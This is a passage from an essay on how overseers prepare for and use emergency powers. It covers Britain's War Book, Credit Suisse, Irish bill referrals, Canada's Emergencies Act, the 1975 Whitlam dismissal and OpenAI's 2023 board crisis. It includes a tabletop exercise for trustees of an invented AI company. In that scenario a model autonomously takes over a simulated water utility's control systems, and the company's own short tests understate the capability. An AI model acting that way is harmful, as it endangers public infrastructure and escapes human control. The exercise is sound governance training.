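Britain's War Book, begun shortly before the First World War, was meant to make officials rely less on memory. It listed what each government department had to do at each stage of an approaching war, who would do it and what orders to send. Officials drafted many of the telegrams in advance, so departments could send them at once when the government declared the "precautionary stage" on 29 July 1914.

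Governments kept and rehearsed versions of the book through the Cold War, but civil servants often played the ministers, so the people who would have made the hardest decisions got the least practice. Upkeep ended in 2004, and a plan like this goes out of date quickly without it, because departments merge, laws change and officials named in it retire.

A ten-page War Book could be enough for a trustee body. For each action the body can take, the book would give the clause that permits it, the votes required, a draft order with blanks for the date and reasons, and the name and telephone number of whoever has to carry it out. A member of staff should ring every number twice a year. The book would make the procedure faster, but the trustees would still need time to decide whether to act.

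Even a current, detailed plan may go unused. After the 2008 crisis, regulators wrote resolution plans for the largest banks, which set out how to restructure a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. The plan for Credit Suisse relied mainly on a bail-in, which turns a bank's debt into shares so that its investors bear the losses. The Swiss authorities had this plan ready in March 2023, when customers were rapidly withdrawing their money, but on Sunday 19 March they announced instead that a rival, UBS, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency legislation to avoid shareholder votes and offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The regulator also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskier bonds.

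The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the episode in October 2023. It concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative and that the general approach was sound, but it listed problems for authorities to fix. A bail-in could conflict with securities law in other countries, especially the United States. Banks needed a public source of emergency cash and had to be ready to use it. Authorities needed to be able to combine a bail-in with other methods, such as selling part of a bank.

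One reason to call this failed preparation is that the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said using the plan would probably have set off a financial crisis. If she was right, the plan was unsuitable for the conditions it was meant for. Another reason is that the Swiss government had said in 2022 that it wanted a law providing emergency public cash for large banks, but had not got one through parliament, so it created the facility by decree during the crisis.

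However, a plan can be useful even if nobody carries it out. The authorities were negotiating against a deadline with UBS, the only serious buyer. Without an alternative, they would have had to accept almost any terms, and if UBS had withdrawn on Sunday evening, they would have had nothing to announce before markets opened on Monday.

The plan was probably a real option, but weaker than its drafters had believed, because officials who feared its effects could not threaten to use it very convincingly. The improvised route also ran into legal trouble later, when a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that wiping out the bonds had been unlawful. The regulator appealed. An overseer should therefore rehearse at least two ways out of a crisis, and the facilitator should make the preferred one fail at some point in the exercise.

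### A half-day exercise for the overseer of an AI company

The exercise below is for a five-member trustee body at an invented AI company. Three votes can delay a release for up to 14 days, and four can remove the chief executive. The members know the week of the exercise but not the day. A facilitator plays everyone outside the trustee body, and an observer keeps score.

The members should take part themselves rather than send staff. The wargaming writer John Curry said in evidence to the UK Parliament that exercises are for staff, while war games "are what the leaders should do". Twomey's wish for vice-regal offices to rehearse constitutional crises rests on the same idea.

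It is Tuesday morning in the scenario, and the company will launch its new model at 09:00 on Thursday. The facilitator sends the messages in the middle column but gives the facts in the right column only if a member asks.

| Time | Message | Available only on request |
|---|---|---|
| 08:45 | The head of safety reports that in an outside evaluator's test the model took over a simulated water company's control systems without human help. | The evaluator told the company last Friday. |
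| 09:00 | The member who knows most about AI is on a flight until 12:30. | Her alternate may vote if two members confirm this in writing. |
| 09:20 | The evaluator sends one page: the model succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. | Each attempt could last eight hours. All three successes came after the fourth hour. |
| 09:40 | The company's research team reports no successes in 200 attempts and calls the evaluator's test unrealistic. | The team stopped every attempt after one hour. |
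| 10:10 | The chief executive says that a week's delay would cost $40 million and asks the trustees to "note" the launch plan. | The figure assumes that every delayed customer goes to a rival. |
| 10:30 | The company will send copies of the model to two cloud providers at noon today. Its lawyer says the trustees may delay a "release", and this is only a transfer. | The trustees' own lawyer thinks a court could go either way. The charter's statement of purpose favours the trustees. |
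| 10:50 | A journalist asks whether the trustees are blocking the launch. | The trustees have not agreed who speaks for them. |
| 11:15 | The company offers to launch on time with a new filter that blocks requests about industrial systems. | Nobody outside the company has tested the filter. The evaluator would need three days. |
| 11:45 | The decision is due in writing, with the votes, the reasons and the date of the next meeting. | – |
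| 11:50 | The engineer in charge of the transfer says he takes orders only from the chief technology officer. | The charter requires all staff to follow a valid trustee order. He has never seen it. |

The exercise stops at noon. The members then have 45 minutes to go through what happened while they still remember why they did it.

Averaging the two test results would be a mistake. If the model succeeded 15 percent of the time under the company's conditions, 200 attempts should have produced about 30 successes, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a hundred trillion. Even if the evaluator was lucky and the true rate is only 3 percent, the chance is about one in 400. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the tests probably differed in some way that matters. A member who asks how they differed will learn that the company gave the model too little time.

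The legal question has no certain answer, and members who wait for one will miss the deadline. They can reduce the risk by wording the order to cover "any transfer of the model outside the company" and citing both the delay clause and the statement of purpose. They can also ask the chief executive to agree to a short pause, which would avoid the dispute.

The members can use the threshold formula to judge the merits of a delay. Suppose a serious attack on water systems would cost $5 billion, and a week's delay to test and improve the filter would avert 30 percent of the expected loss. If the delay costs $40 million, it is better than doing nothing when the chance of such an attack is above about 2.7 percent ($40 million divided by 30 percent of $5 billion). Members may disagree about whether the chance is that high. They should also notice that the $40 million estimate came from the company,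 and that a lower estimate would lower the threshold.

The facilitator should prepare another version in which the evaluator accidentally left a password in the test system, so the successes mean very little. Members who have only rehearsed real dangers may learn to stop everything. For the same reason, the scoring sheet rewards how members reach a decision, whatever they decide.

| Step | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
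|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Every available member replies within 15 minutes | Every available member replies within an hour | Someone takes longer |
| Assemble a quorum | Three members join by 09:15, and two confirm the alternate in writing | Three members join, but nobody deals with the alternate | Nobody checks the quorum |
| Understand the evidence | Members find out that the attempts lasted different times | Members ask why the results differ but do not find out | Members choose the result they prefer |
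| Decide lawfully | By 11:45 members record a decision, with the clause, the votes and its effect on the noon transfer | The decision is on time but leaves out one of these | The decision is late, or there is none |
| Get the decision carried out | The engineer confirms by noon what he will do about the transfer | Members send him the decision but get no confirmation | Nobody contacts him |

The overall result is the lowest of the five scores, not the total. A board that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 fails, even though its total is 8 out of 10.

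### How often to repeat it and how to fix what it finds

The research gives only rough guidance on how often to practise. If trustees forgot at the rate Tatel found for accuracy in physical skills, and that rate stayed constant, they would lose just under half of the benefit of practice after six months and nearly all of it after a year. Studies of medical skills disagree. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between retraining every three months and every six. *Training for pediatric cannot intubate cannot oxygenate* cites specialists who kept a surgical airway skill for 12 or 15 months and others who began losing it after three, and suggests annual practice.

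Turnover is a stronger reason to practise every year. Suppose members serve six-year terms and join at random times. With an annual exercise, a new member waits six months on average for the first one, so each seat has an unpractised member 8 percent of the time. With an exercise every three years, this rises to 25 percent. In a body with five seats, the chance that at least one member has never practised is about 35 percent with annual exercises and 76 percent with three-yearly ones. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. That interval may be reasonable for an exercise involving thousands of people, but five trustees can meet for one morning a year.

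A sensible programme for a trustee body would have three parts:

- a full exercise every year, with a new scenario and at least one member missing
- an unannounced call every six months, in which members have to assemble a quorum and send a practice order
- a short version of the latest exercise for each new member and alternate within a month of joining

Practical steps outside the boardroom, such as shutting down a data centre, need separate rehearsals by the people who would carry them out.

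None of this would have helped the Treasury in 2004, because it had already done the exercise. Interspill's *Crisis Exercises* describes weaknesses that recur after real incidents "despite exercises", and another witness told the UK Parliament that lessons could be carried forward better everywhere. Long lists are part of the problem, because officials given 22 lessons can complete the eight easiest and show steady progress. The trustees should put the finding that affects their weakest step first and fix it before spending money on the others.

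Each finding needs a named person, a deadline, a budget and a test to show whether the repair worked. In the AI exercise, the engineer had never seen the clause that required him to obey. Sending him a copy is easy to record as done, but a better test is to phone whoever holds his job six months later, without warning, and ask whose order would stop a transfer. The next full exercise should include the same weakness in a different form.

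Publishing the results of an exercise helps when the person responsible for fixing a problem would rather wait. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. A trustee body could do the same, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Some fixes, such as a change to staff contracts, depend on the company. In those cases, the charter could bar major releases while the fix for a serious finding is more than six months overdue, just as it could pause a release when required information is missing.

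## Building acceptance before the power is used and reviewing it afterwards

The engineer in the AI exercise refused an order because he had never seen the clause behind it. The clause would show him that the trustees have the legal power to stop work his managers approved, but he and the company's investors may still wonder why five part-time trustees should have that power.

Legality depends on a text and the courts that interpret it, while legitimacy depends on the people who have to comply, so an overseer can have either one without the other. In 1976 Ireland's president used a power as the constitution prescribed, but resigned within weeks after a minister publicly insulted him. In 2022 Canada's government declared an emergency with the support of the House of Commons, and an official inquiry later accepted its reasons, but two courts have ruled the declaration unlawful.

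### Where acceptance comes from

An election gives overseers the most obvious claim to obedience, but most overseers are not elected. A credible selection process partly makes up for this. Staff have more reason to trust overseers chosen by several independent appointers than overseers who are old friends of the founder.

Before it needs to use its powers, an overseer can publish the criteria it will apply and build a record of impartial conduct. The record is harder to build because the overseer makes few decisions that could show impartiality, so even small decisions matter more than they seem to. Trustees who have publicly backed the company in one dispute and criticised it in another have given evidence of impartiality that silent trustees have not.

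An overseer should give its reasons as soon as it acts and keep them consistent, because people will judge them. Ben Bernanke's explanation for letting Lehman Brothers fail changed within weeks, and economists were still arguing about his motives years later. A guarantee of later review also helps, because someone who doubts an order can obey it and expect an independent person to examine it afterwards.

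### The case against unelected overseers

Suppose trustees who have said nothing in public for nine years delay a product on which a company has staked its future. The chief executive can make a strong case against them. The managers have made thousands of decisions in that time and have answered for the bad ones to directors, customers and regulators. Nobody can tell whether the trustees' judgment is any good, because they have made no decisions. The chief executive can also argue that the trustees should have spoken earlier if the company was becoming dangerous, and that they lose nothing if they are wrong.

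That last complaint is weak, since the trustees are there precisely because they have no money at stake. The others are harder to answer.

Even when the powers are narrow and written down, people who joined or invested in the company have not necessarily accepted them. Those who bought shares when the company was doing well may never have read the clause. People also cannot consent to terms they cannot read, which was a fair complaint about Anthropic's trust agreement while the company kept it private. Even narrow wording can be disputed, as Canada found.

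The company's right to appeal means the trustees do not have the last word, but appeals usually go to judges or arbitrators, who are also unelected, and they take a long time. Canada's emergency measures lasted nine days, and the litigation over them is in its fifth year. If an appeal suspends the trustees' order until it is decided, the company can avoid a short delay just by appealing.

It is better for the overseer to hand the decision to people with a stronger claim to make it. A governor-general who dismisses a government, for example, can let voters choose the next one. This does not always protect the overseer. After Sir John Kerr dismissed Australia's government, voters heavily rejected it too, but the affair still damaged his office. Handing over the decision also works less well in a company, where the voters would be shareholders who stand to profit from the product that the trustees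 want to delay, and the people it might harm would have no vote. Trustees can instead order a short delay, publish their reasons and leave the final decision to a regulator, if one has the power to act.

The objection is therefore strong against trustees who remove a chief executive on their own judgment, but much weaker against trustees who pause a decision so that someone else can examine it.

### Ireland's power to refer bills

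Under Article 26 of the constitution, Ireland's president can pause a decision in this way by sending most kinds of bill to the Supreme Court before signing them. *The History and Use of Article 26* (Hogan, 2023) explains that she must first hear the Council of State, an advisory group that includes the taoiseach (the prime minister), the attorney general, senior judges, former holders of high office and up to seven people of her own choosing. Members give their views in turn and do not vote (The Irish Times, 2024). Their discussion is confidential, and the president decides alone.

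The court then assigns lawyers to argue against the bill, while the attorney general's team defends it. At least five judges hear the case, and they have 60 days to give a single judgment. If they find any provision they examine unconstitutional, the whole bill fails. If they uphold the bill, nobody can challenge its constitutionality again. John Hearne, who helped draft the constitution, thought the procedure would save a president from having to automatically sign an invalid bill that a government had forced through with its majority.

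Irish presidents have referred 16 bills to the Supreme Court in 88 years, according to the Irish Examiner's *President Connolly considers referring migration bill to Supreme Court*. The court upheld nine and struck down seven. Presidents have convened the Council of State about 30 times to discuss bills, so the public has seen at least the first step of the referral procedure about once every three years.

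Some of the defeats mattered. For decades the Irish state had charged patients in public nursing homes fees that had no legal basis. A 2004 bill would have legalised the fees retrospectively and ended the patients' right to recover their money. President Mary McAleese referred the bill to the court, which struck it down.

Elections cannot fully explain why governments have accepted these defeats. Three presidents, Douglas Hyde, Cearbhall Ó Dálaigh and Patrick Hillery, never faced a contested presidential election. They made seven of the 16 referrals, and the court struck down three of those seven bills. Agreement among the parties on a president seems to have secured acceptance about as well as a vote, which is mildly encouraging for bodies that cannot hold elections.

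### The president who resigned

Ó Dálaigh was one of the three, and using the power ended his presidency. In 1976 he referred an Emergency Powers Bill that the government had introduced after the murder of the British ambassador. The court upheld the bill, as it had another security bill he had referred. He signed it at midnight on 15 October, and an IRA bomb killed a police officer, Michael Clerkin, soon afterwards. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, some members of the government thought the president's delay had contributed to the death.

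On 18 October the defence minister, Paddy Donegan, told an audience of soldiers that the president was "a thundering disgrace". The Irish Times' *'Thundering disgrace' led to resignation* uses the government's files to describe the next few days. Donegan tried to apologise in person, but Ó Dálaigh refused to see him. Donegan then apologised in writing, and the president replied with a three-page letter defending the referral. The taoiseach, Liam Cosgrave, kept Donegan in his post. Ó Dálaigh resigned on 22 October, according to the official notice by his secretary, Ó Flathartaigh (1976). The Irish Echo's *Throwback Thursday* (2016) reports that he said he was protecting the "dignity and independence of the presidency".

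The president's legal right to refer the bill was hardly disputed. In the parliamentary debate, Dáil Éireann's *Call for Resignation of Minister* (1976), Cosgrave said that the president's constitutional functions had "not been brought into question". He was answering opposition leader Jack Lynch, who had argued in effect that a minister who insults a president for using a power also weakens the power. Lynch also saw a flaw in the constitution, which barred the president from addressing the nation or parliament about the attack without the approval of the government whose minister had made it.

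The Irish Times' *Naivete blighted Ó Dálaigh's tenure* argues that Clerkin's murder, not the referral, led to the attack on the president. This is probably half right, since the murder mattered to ministers partly because they blamed it on the delay caused by the referral. Even a mild power can cause a bitter dispute if something terrible happens during the delay. Trustees who delay a security update, for example, should explain at the time what harm the delay might cause and why they think it is worth the risk.

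### Whether modest use keeps a power acceptable

Irish presidents continued to refer bills to the court after the resignation. Hillery, the next president, referred three, and the court struck down two. His successor, Mary Robinson, referred four. After McAleese's referral in December 2004, no president used the power until October 2023.

Hogan attributes the decline largely to non-political causes. A president who refers a bill risks protecting a bad law for ever, because nobody can challenge it if the court upholds it. President Michael D. Higgins gave this as a reason for caution in 2013, two years into a 14-year presidency in which he made only one referral. Governments also prefer to ask the attorney general privately whether a bill is constitutional before they introduce it. That is quicker than a referral and avoids the embarrassment of losing in court.

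In April 2026 President Catherine Connolly convened the Council of State over a bill that changed Ireland's asylum system. The taoiseach, Micheál Martin, called the bill constitutional but said the president was fully within her rights to seek advice. Two days later she signed it. Her spokesperson said her concerns remained, and that signing it left people free to challenge it later on the facts of a real case, according to The Journal's *Connolly remains concerned about International Protection Bill 2026*. She had made her doubts public without blocking the bill, and the government welcomed her decision.

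A sceptic could say that governments tolerate the power because it seldom hurts them. In *Any battle between Catherine Connolly and the Government will be purely symbolic* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Eoin Daly argues that the procedure reflects consensus among insiders more than it acts as a real check. The attorney general, who sits on the Council of State, will already have formed a view of the bill. Governments sometimes welcome a referral because it settles a doubt early. In France, by contrast, 60 members of either house of parliament can send a bill to the constitutional court, so the opposition can start the process.

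Daly is right about the Council of State, and Hogan adds that the president has no legal adviser of her own, although Robinson twice obtained outside advice. But the referral procedure has defeated seven government bills, so it is more than symbolic. The Irish record suggests that modest use helps to keep a power acceptable. One of the 16 referrals caused a constitutional crisis, and governments continued to comply afterwards. But Ireland is only one country, and its president only refers a question to judges, who decide it. Its record doesn't show that governments would accept a president who blocked bills on her own judgment.

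A trustee body could copy the useful part by sending one important company decision to an outside reviewer every two years and publishing the result. A fixed schedule would make it harder to accuse the trustees of provoking a conflict. The reviewer's approval should not protect the decision from later challenge, or the trustees may become as reluctant to seek review as Higgins was.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

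Canada's Parliament tried to make a much stronger power acceptable by building review into it. The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to intern people in both world wars and to arrest hundreds without charge in 1970. The new law defines emergencies narrowly to prevent such abuses. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to Canada's security has created a national emergency, and that no existing law can deal with it effectively.

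The cabinet must ask Parliament to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days. Parliament can revoke it at any time, and it lapses after 30 days unless the cabinet renews it. After the declaration ends, the cabinet has 60 days to set up an inquiry, whose report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the declaration's end. The government therefore knows when it acts that an inquiry will examine its decision in public within about a year.

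No government used the Act for 34 years. Then, in early 2022, protesters opposed to the government and Covid-19 restrictions, many of them in large trucks, blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks. Others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, under which it banned some gatherings and ordered banks to freeze the assets of people involved. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later, and the government revoked it on 23 February, after police had cleared the streets.

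Judge Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high standard. He added that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree.

In January 2024, Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there was "no national emergency justifying the invocation" of the Emergencies Act. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed, and held that the measures had also violated freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. The three appeal judges were unanimous, which is striking because courts have usually deferred to governments on emergencies, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* points out. The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association,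 which brought one of the challenges.

### How the inquiry and the courts reached different answers

Rouleau's inquiry had to examine what led to the declaration and how the government used its powers, but his conclusion had no legal force. The courts had the separate job of deciding whether the cabinet had stayed within the Act.

Rouleau and Mosley also applied the Act's definition differently. Police had found weapons and made arrests at the border blockade in Coutts, Alberta. Rouleau thought ministers could reasonably fear serious violence elsewhere, although Canada's intelligence service had not found a threat to national security under its own legal test. Mosley wanted evidence of a similar armed group elsewhere. He noted that police had dealt with the Coutts blockade under ordinary criminal law, which counted against the claim that existing laws were inadequate.

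The government argues that the courts judged its decision in hindsight. According to the Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), it says the judges should have asked whether ministers acted reasonably on the information they had, but instead decided for themselves whether grounds for an emergency existed. Mosley gave this argument some support by acknowledging that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been at the table with them. But the appeal court faults the government in its summary for not showing that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" in a national emergency, which is the Act's own test and does not require the emergency to turn out to be real.

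Hindsight is a serious problem for any overseer that acts on small chances of great harm. Under the invented figures in the earlier ladder of acts, an overseer should halt a project at a 5 percent chance of harm, but 19 out of 20 such projects would have caused no harm anyway. A reviewer who asks only whether harm would have occurred will condemn those 19 halts, even though they were good decisions.

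Drafters who want trustees to act on a small chance of an emergency should say so in the rule that triggers the power. "Reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency exists" is a far stricter test than a 5 percent chance of one, so an overseer that halts a project at 5 percent would break a rule with that wording. Drafters should also tell the reviewer to judge separately whether the decision was lawful and reasonable given what the trustees knew, and whether the danger was real. Finding out whether the danger was real helps trustees improve their judgment, but it should not decide whether they acted properly.

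The effect of the conflicting findings on public trust is unclear. Each side can now quote an official verdict in its favour, and ministers facing another crisis will not know how much evidence they need until the Supreme Court rules. An inquiry alone might have reassured fewer people, because the cabinet that used the power also chose the person who led the inquiry. The courts' rulings showed that the government did not control the outcome. The dispute has also been more about one use of the Act than about the Act itself. Even the CCLA accepts that such powers "are necessary in extreme circumstances", which puts the Act in a better position than Canada's disallowance power.

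The appeal court also called the implementation of the order to banks "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". In the 34 years that the power went unused, the government could have prepared a draft order, with a procedure for deciding whose accounts banks should report.

For a trustee body, the company's charter should name the reviewer, or an outside party to appoint one, before any dispute starts. It should also set a deadline for the review, perhaps 90 days, and state whose finding prevails if a court later disagrees with the reviewer.

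### What an AI overseer can publish in quiet years

An overseer of an AI company cannot publish security weaknesses or details of dangerous tests, but it can still show that it is paying attention. The figures in this sample annual statement are invented.

| Item | Specimen entry | How to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | "We meet within 48 hours if a model fails a safety test, and may then delay its release." | Leave out test details that would help an attacker |
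| Attendance | "All five seats were filled for 325 days. We held 12 meetings, and every member in office attended 10 of them." | None needed |
| Questions and warnings | "We have asked 90 formal questions and given two warnings in three years." | Give three-year totals, so that readers cannot match a warning to a particular product |
| Exercises | "We held one full exercise and two unannounced calls. Contacting staff was the weakest step, and we retested it in May." | Describe a weakness only after repairing it |
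| Requests refused | "The company refused two of our 40 requests for information and answered three late." | Give the general type of information, such as security or staffing |

If the trustees publish their criteria beforehand, outsiders can check after a crisis whether the trustees followed them. Publishing the criteria should not make them much easier to evade, because the company can already read its own charter.

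The number of warnings is the easiest figure to misread. If there were no warnings after 90 questions, the company's answers may have been good, but having neither warnings nor questions suggests that the trustees weren't monitoring the company. Warnings could increase because the company is behaving worse or because the trustees are more alert. Trustees may also be tempted to ask trivial questions to look busy, so an outside auditor should read a sample of the questions each year and report on whether they were worth asking.

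The trustees should publish the statement on the same date every year and in the same form, even when they have little to report. If they publish only when something has happened, publishing reveals that something has. A fixed date also avoids any suggestion that they timed bad news to affect the share price.

The company may check a draft of the statement for secrets, but it should not be able to block the statement, and the trustees should be free to say that the company removed something. The trustees also need the right to reply if managers attack them in public, a right Ó Dálaigh did not have.

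## Carrying out the decision: Canberra in 1975 and OpenAI in 2023

Trustees whom the public respects can still fail when they act, because other people have to carry out the decision and some of them will try to undo it. Sir John Kerr's dismissal of the Australian government in 1975 held, although government lawyers doubted that his power to do it still existed. OpenAI's directors had a much clearer right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but their decision was reversed within days.

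### A budget the Senate would not pass

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate, which can reject spending bills. Its position there worsened in 1975, when one Labor senator became a judge and another died. By convention, states replaced a departing senator with someone from the same party, but Madden and Laing note in *The dismissal* that both replacements came from outside Labor.

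On 16 October the Senate resolved to hold up the budget until the government called an election. The contents of the budget hardly mattered to the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, who wanted to force Whitlam out. Whitlam replied that only the House could decide who governed. But in 1970, when he was in opposition, he had said that Labor would vote against a budget bill in both houses to destroy the government, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75*.

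Parliament had approved enough money, known as *supply*, to run public services for five months. By early November the government seemed likely to run out of money before the end of the month. Whitlam hoped to borrow from private banks, but some doubted that this was legal. Monash Lens' *Whitlam dismissal 50 years on* cites Twomey's finding that only one Westminster-style government had lasted for any length of time without supply, in Victoria in 1865. American government shutdowns suggest that a short gap is survivable, but nobody in Canberra had much experience of one.

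### Kerr's preparations

In August, two months before the Senate acted, Kerr began discussing his powers with a friend, the High Court judge Sir Anthony Mason. *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr's Account Of Their Discussions* (Farnsworth, 2012) reprints the statement in which Mason described their talks 37 years later. Mason says he told Kerr that Whitlam should first have the chance to call an election, and should know that Kerr would dismiss him if he refused.

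Kerr also asked the government's lawyers for an opinion, but by 6 November he had only an unfinished draft. In it, they accepted that the power to force an election had existed, but argued from desuetude that governors-general had used it so rarely that there was grave doubt whether it still did. Kerr was thus facing this argument in the middle of a crisis. Fraser, by contrast, told him that the power would be "destroyed forever" if Kerr did not use it in this crisis, and that Fraser would have to say so in public. Kerr wrote to the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, that this had "an element of threat about it" (Australian Monarchist League, *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*). Fraser's warning was a poor reason to act, because fear of losing a power has no bearing on whether the conditions for using it have been met. Fraser also had an interest in the outcome,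 since he stood to become prime minister.

On Sunday 9 November Kerr told Mason that he had decided to dismiss Whitlam. An election before Christmas had to be on 13 December, and officials needed instructions by Wednesday. Mason expressed relief that the crisis would end. Over dinner he advised Kerr to warn Whitlam, before handing over any letter, that he would lose office unless he agreed to an election, and Kerr replied that he knew that.

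The next day Kerr consulted the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, a former Liberal minister, although Whitlam had told him not to. Barwick advised in writing that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must call an election or resign, and that Kerr could dismiss one who did neither. Kerr (1978) recalls in *November the Eleventh* that he drafted his statement of reasons that same day so that it would be ready.

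### The afternoon of 11 November

Whitlam came to Government House at lunchtime on Tuesday to ask for an election for half the Senate. Kerr gave him a letter of dismissal, on which someone wrote "1300 hrs", according to the National Archives of Australia. Kerr then swore in Fraser, who promised to get the budget through the Senate, recommend an election for both houses, and start no new policies in the meantime.

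Whitlam went home to lunch without telling Labor's senators that he had been dismissed, so when the Senate resumed, their leader still believed he spoke for the government. Senators spent about twenty minutes on rules for when postal officials could open people's mail. Then they passed the budget, which surprised Labor's leader, who did not know why the opposition had given way.

A few minutes later, at 2.34 p.m., Fraser told the House that he was prime minister. The Parliament of Australia's *Votes and Proceedings* (1975) records that the House voted no confidence in him by 64 to 54 and asked the Speaker to have Kerr recall Whitlam. Whitlam pointed out that the budget had passed, so the deadlock was over. The Speaker obtained an appointment with Kerr for 4.45 p.m., but Kerr dissolved both houses at 4.30, according to the Parliament of Australia's *House of Representatives Practice*. The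 legal ground for the election was 21 other bills from Whitlam's government that the Senate had twice refused to pass.

The plan could easily have failed. Evans (2009) explains in *1975 Revisited* that Labor could have used parliamentary procedure to stop the budget after the dismissal, or at least to make its passage legally doubtful. Kerr would then have had a prime minister with no majority and no money. He would have had to either dissolve parliament, causing the financial crisis he wanted to prevent, or reinstate Whitlam. Twomey thinks that if Kerr had reinstated Whitlam, Kerr would have had to resign or face dismissal himself.

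Harry Evans, then a junior Senate official, thought the danger so obvious that he bet a colleague that Kerr would not act. He says someone privately warned the opposition about it at least once. Yet neither side asked for written advice on procedure in the 26 days between the first refusal and the dismissal.

Twomey calls the chance that Whitlam would go to lunch without telling his senators "infinitely small". Even if it were one in ten, and informed senators blocked the budget half the time, the plan would have worked in 55 percent of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), which is poor odds for something Kerr could try only once.

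### The arguments over Kerr

Kerr published his reasons the same day. He argued (copy held by the National Archives of Australia) that the Senate had a legal power to refuse supply, that a government without supply cannot continue, and that an election would let voters settle a dispute the two leaders could not. A defence published by Swinburne University (2020) describes this reasoning as eloquent and succinct. Mason believed that Kerr did his duty except in giving no warning, and that critics had vilified Kerr unfairly.

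The constitutional lawyer Michael Coper makes the best case against Kerr, in an essay reprinted in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *The end?*. The rule that a government without supply must go comes from Britain, where a government can lose supply only by losing the support of the lower house. Whitlam had never lost that support. Coper thinks Kerr should have accepted the request for a half-Senate election, and that dismissal was at least premature. Some opposition senators were reportedly uneasy about blocking the budget, and Kerr acted before anyone could find out whether they would let it pass.

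The main question is how long Kerr could have waited. The government still had some money, so waiting a few more days would not have closed any of its offices. But an election called after Wednesday could not be held before Christmas, and if the senators had kept blocking the budget, the country might have gone into the new year without one. Evans thinks that two sound principles conflicted, and that another governor-general with equally persuasive advice could have chosen the other one. That seems right, so Kerr's decision to force an election was defensible, though not the only defensible one.

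Kerr's treatment of the House is harder to defend. Mason told him by telephone that the no-confidence vote was irrelevant, since Fraser was only a caretaker until the election. That answers the legal point, but Kerr could have met the Speaker, explained this and dissolved parliament an hour later.

### What the Palace letters added

In 2020 the National Archives released 212 letters from Kerr's time in office, most of them between Kerr and Charteris. They show that Kerr did not tell the Queen in advance of the dismissal. Charteris had advised that the reserve powers existed but should be used only "in the last resort", according to The Conversation's *Palace letters show the queen did not advise, or encourage, Kerr…*. In a letter a week before the dismissal, Charteris also mentioned that the power to dissolve parliament had long gone unused, infonews.ca reported.

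The Conversation's *Palace letters reveal the palace's fingerprints on the dismissal of the Whitlam government* argues from the same letters that the palace nudged Kerr toward the dismissal. In September Charteris added a handwritten postscript referring Kerr to a Canadian expert's opinion that it is always proper to "grant a dissolution" when parliament refuses supply. The postscript is weaker evidence than it looks, because a governor-general grants a dissolution when a prime minister asks for one, and Whitlam had not asked.

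The letters cast more doubt on Kerr's claim that he had no other option. In September he had reported that Whitlam planned to hold a half-Senate election and then, if the Senate still refused supply, an election for both houses in February 1976. Kerr wrote that by November Whitlam was refusing ever to call a House election while the Senate withheld supply. Both reports may be accurate, since Whitlam could have hardened his position. But if a warning had led Whitlam to return to the February plan, Kerr would have had something to negotiate over.

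The letters also show that Kerr had good reason to fear for his job. The Palace had told him that the Queen would dislike an instruction to dismiss him but would eventually follow it. An overseer has a personal interest in acting first when the other side can remove him, and nobody can now say how much that interest influenced Kerr.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, under a structure the company has since changed. The board had nine members at the start of the year. Three left, and the other six could not agree on replacements. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes would not have been a majority of nine, so the vacancies made it easier for the board to act. Sutskever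 later testified that he had been waiting for a time when most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that they had not known Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example reported by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork, which showed that the panel had approved only one.

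In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing message because he feared what Altman would do if he learned of it. Most of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people involved. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

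### Four days in November

The directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day they dismissed Altman on a video call. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, a phrase Stokel-Walker quotes, and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal only about a minute before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed.

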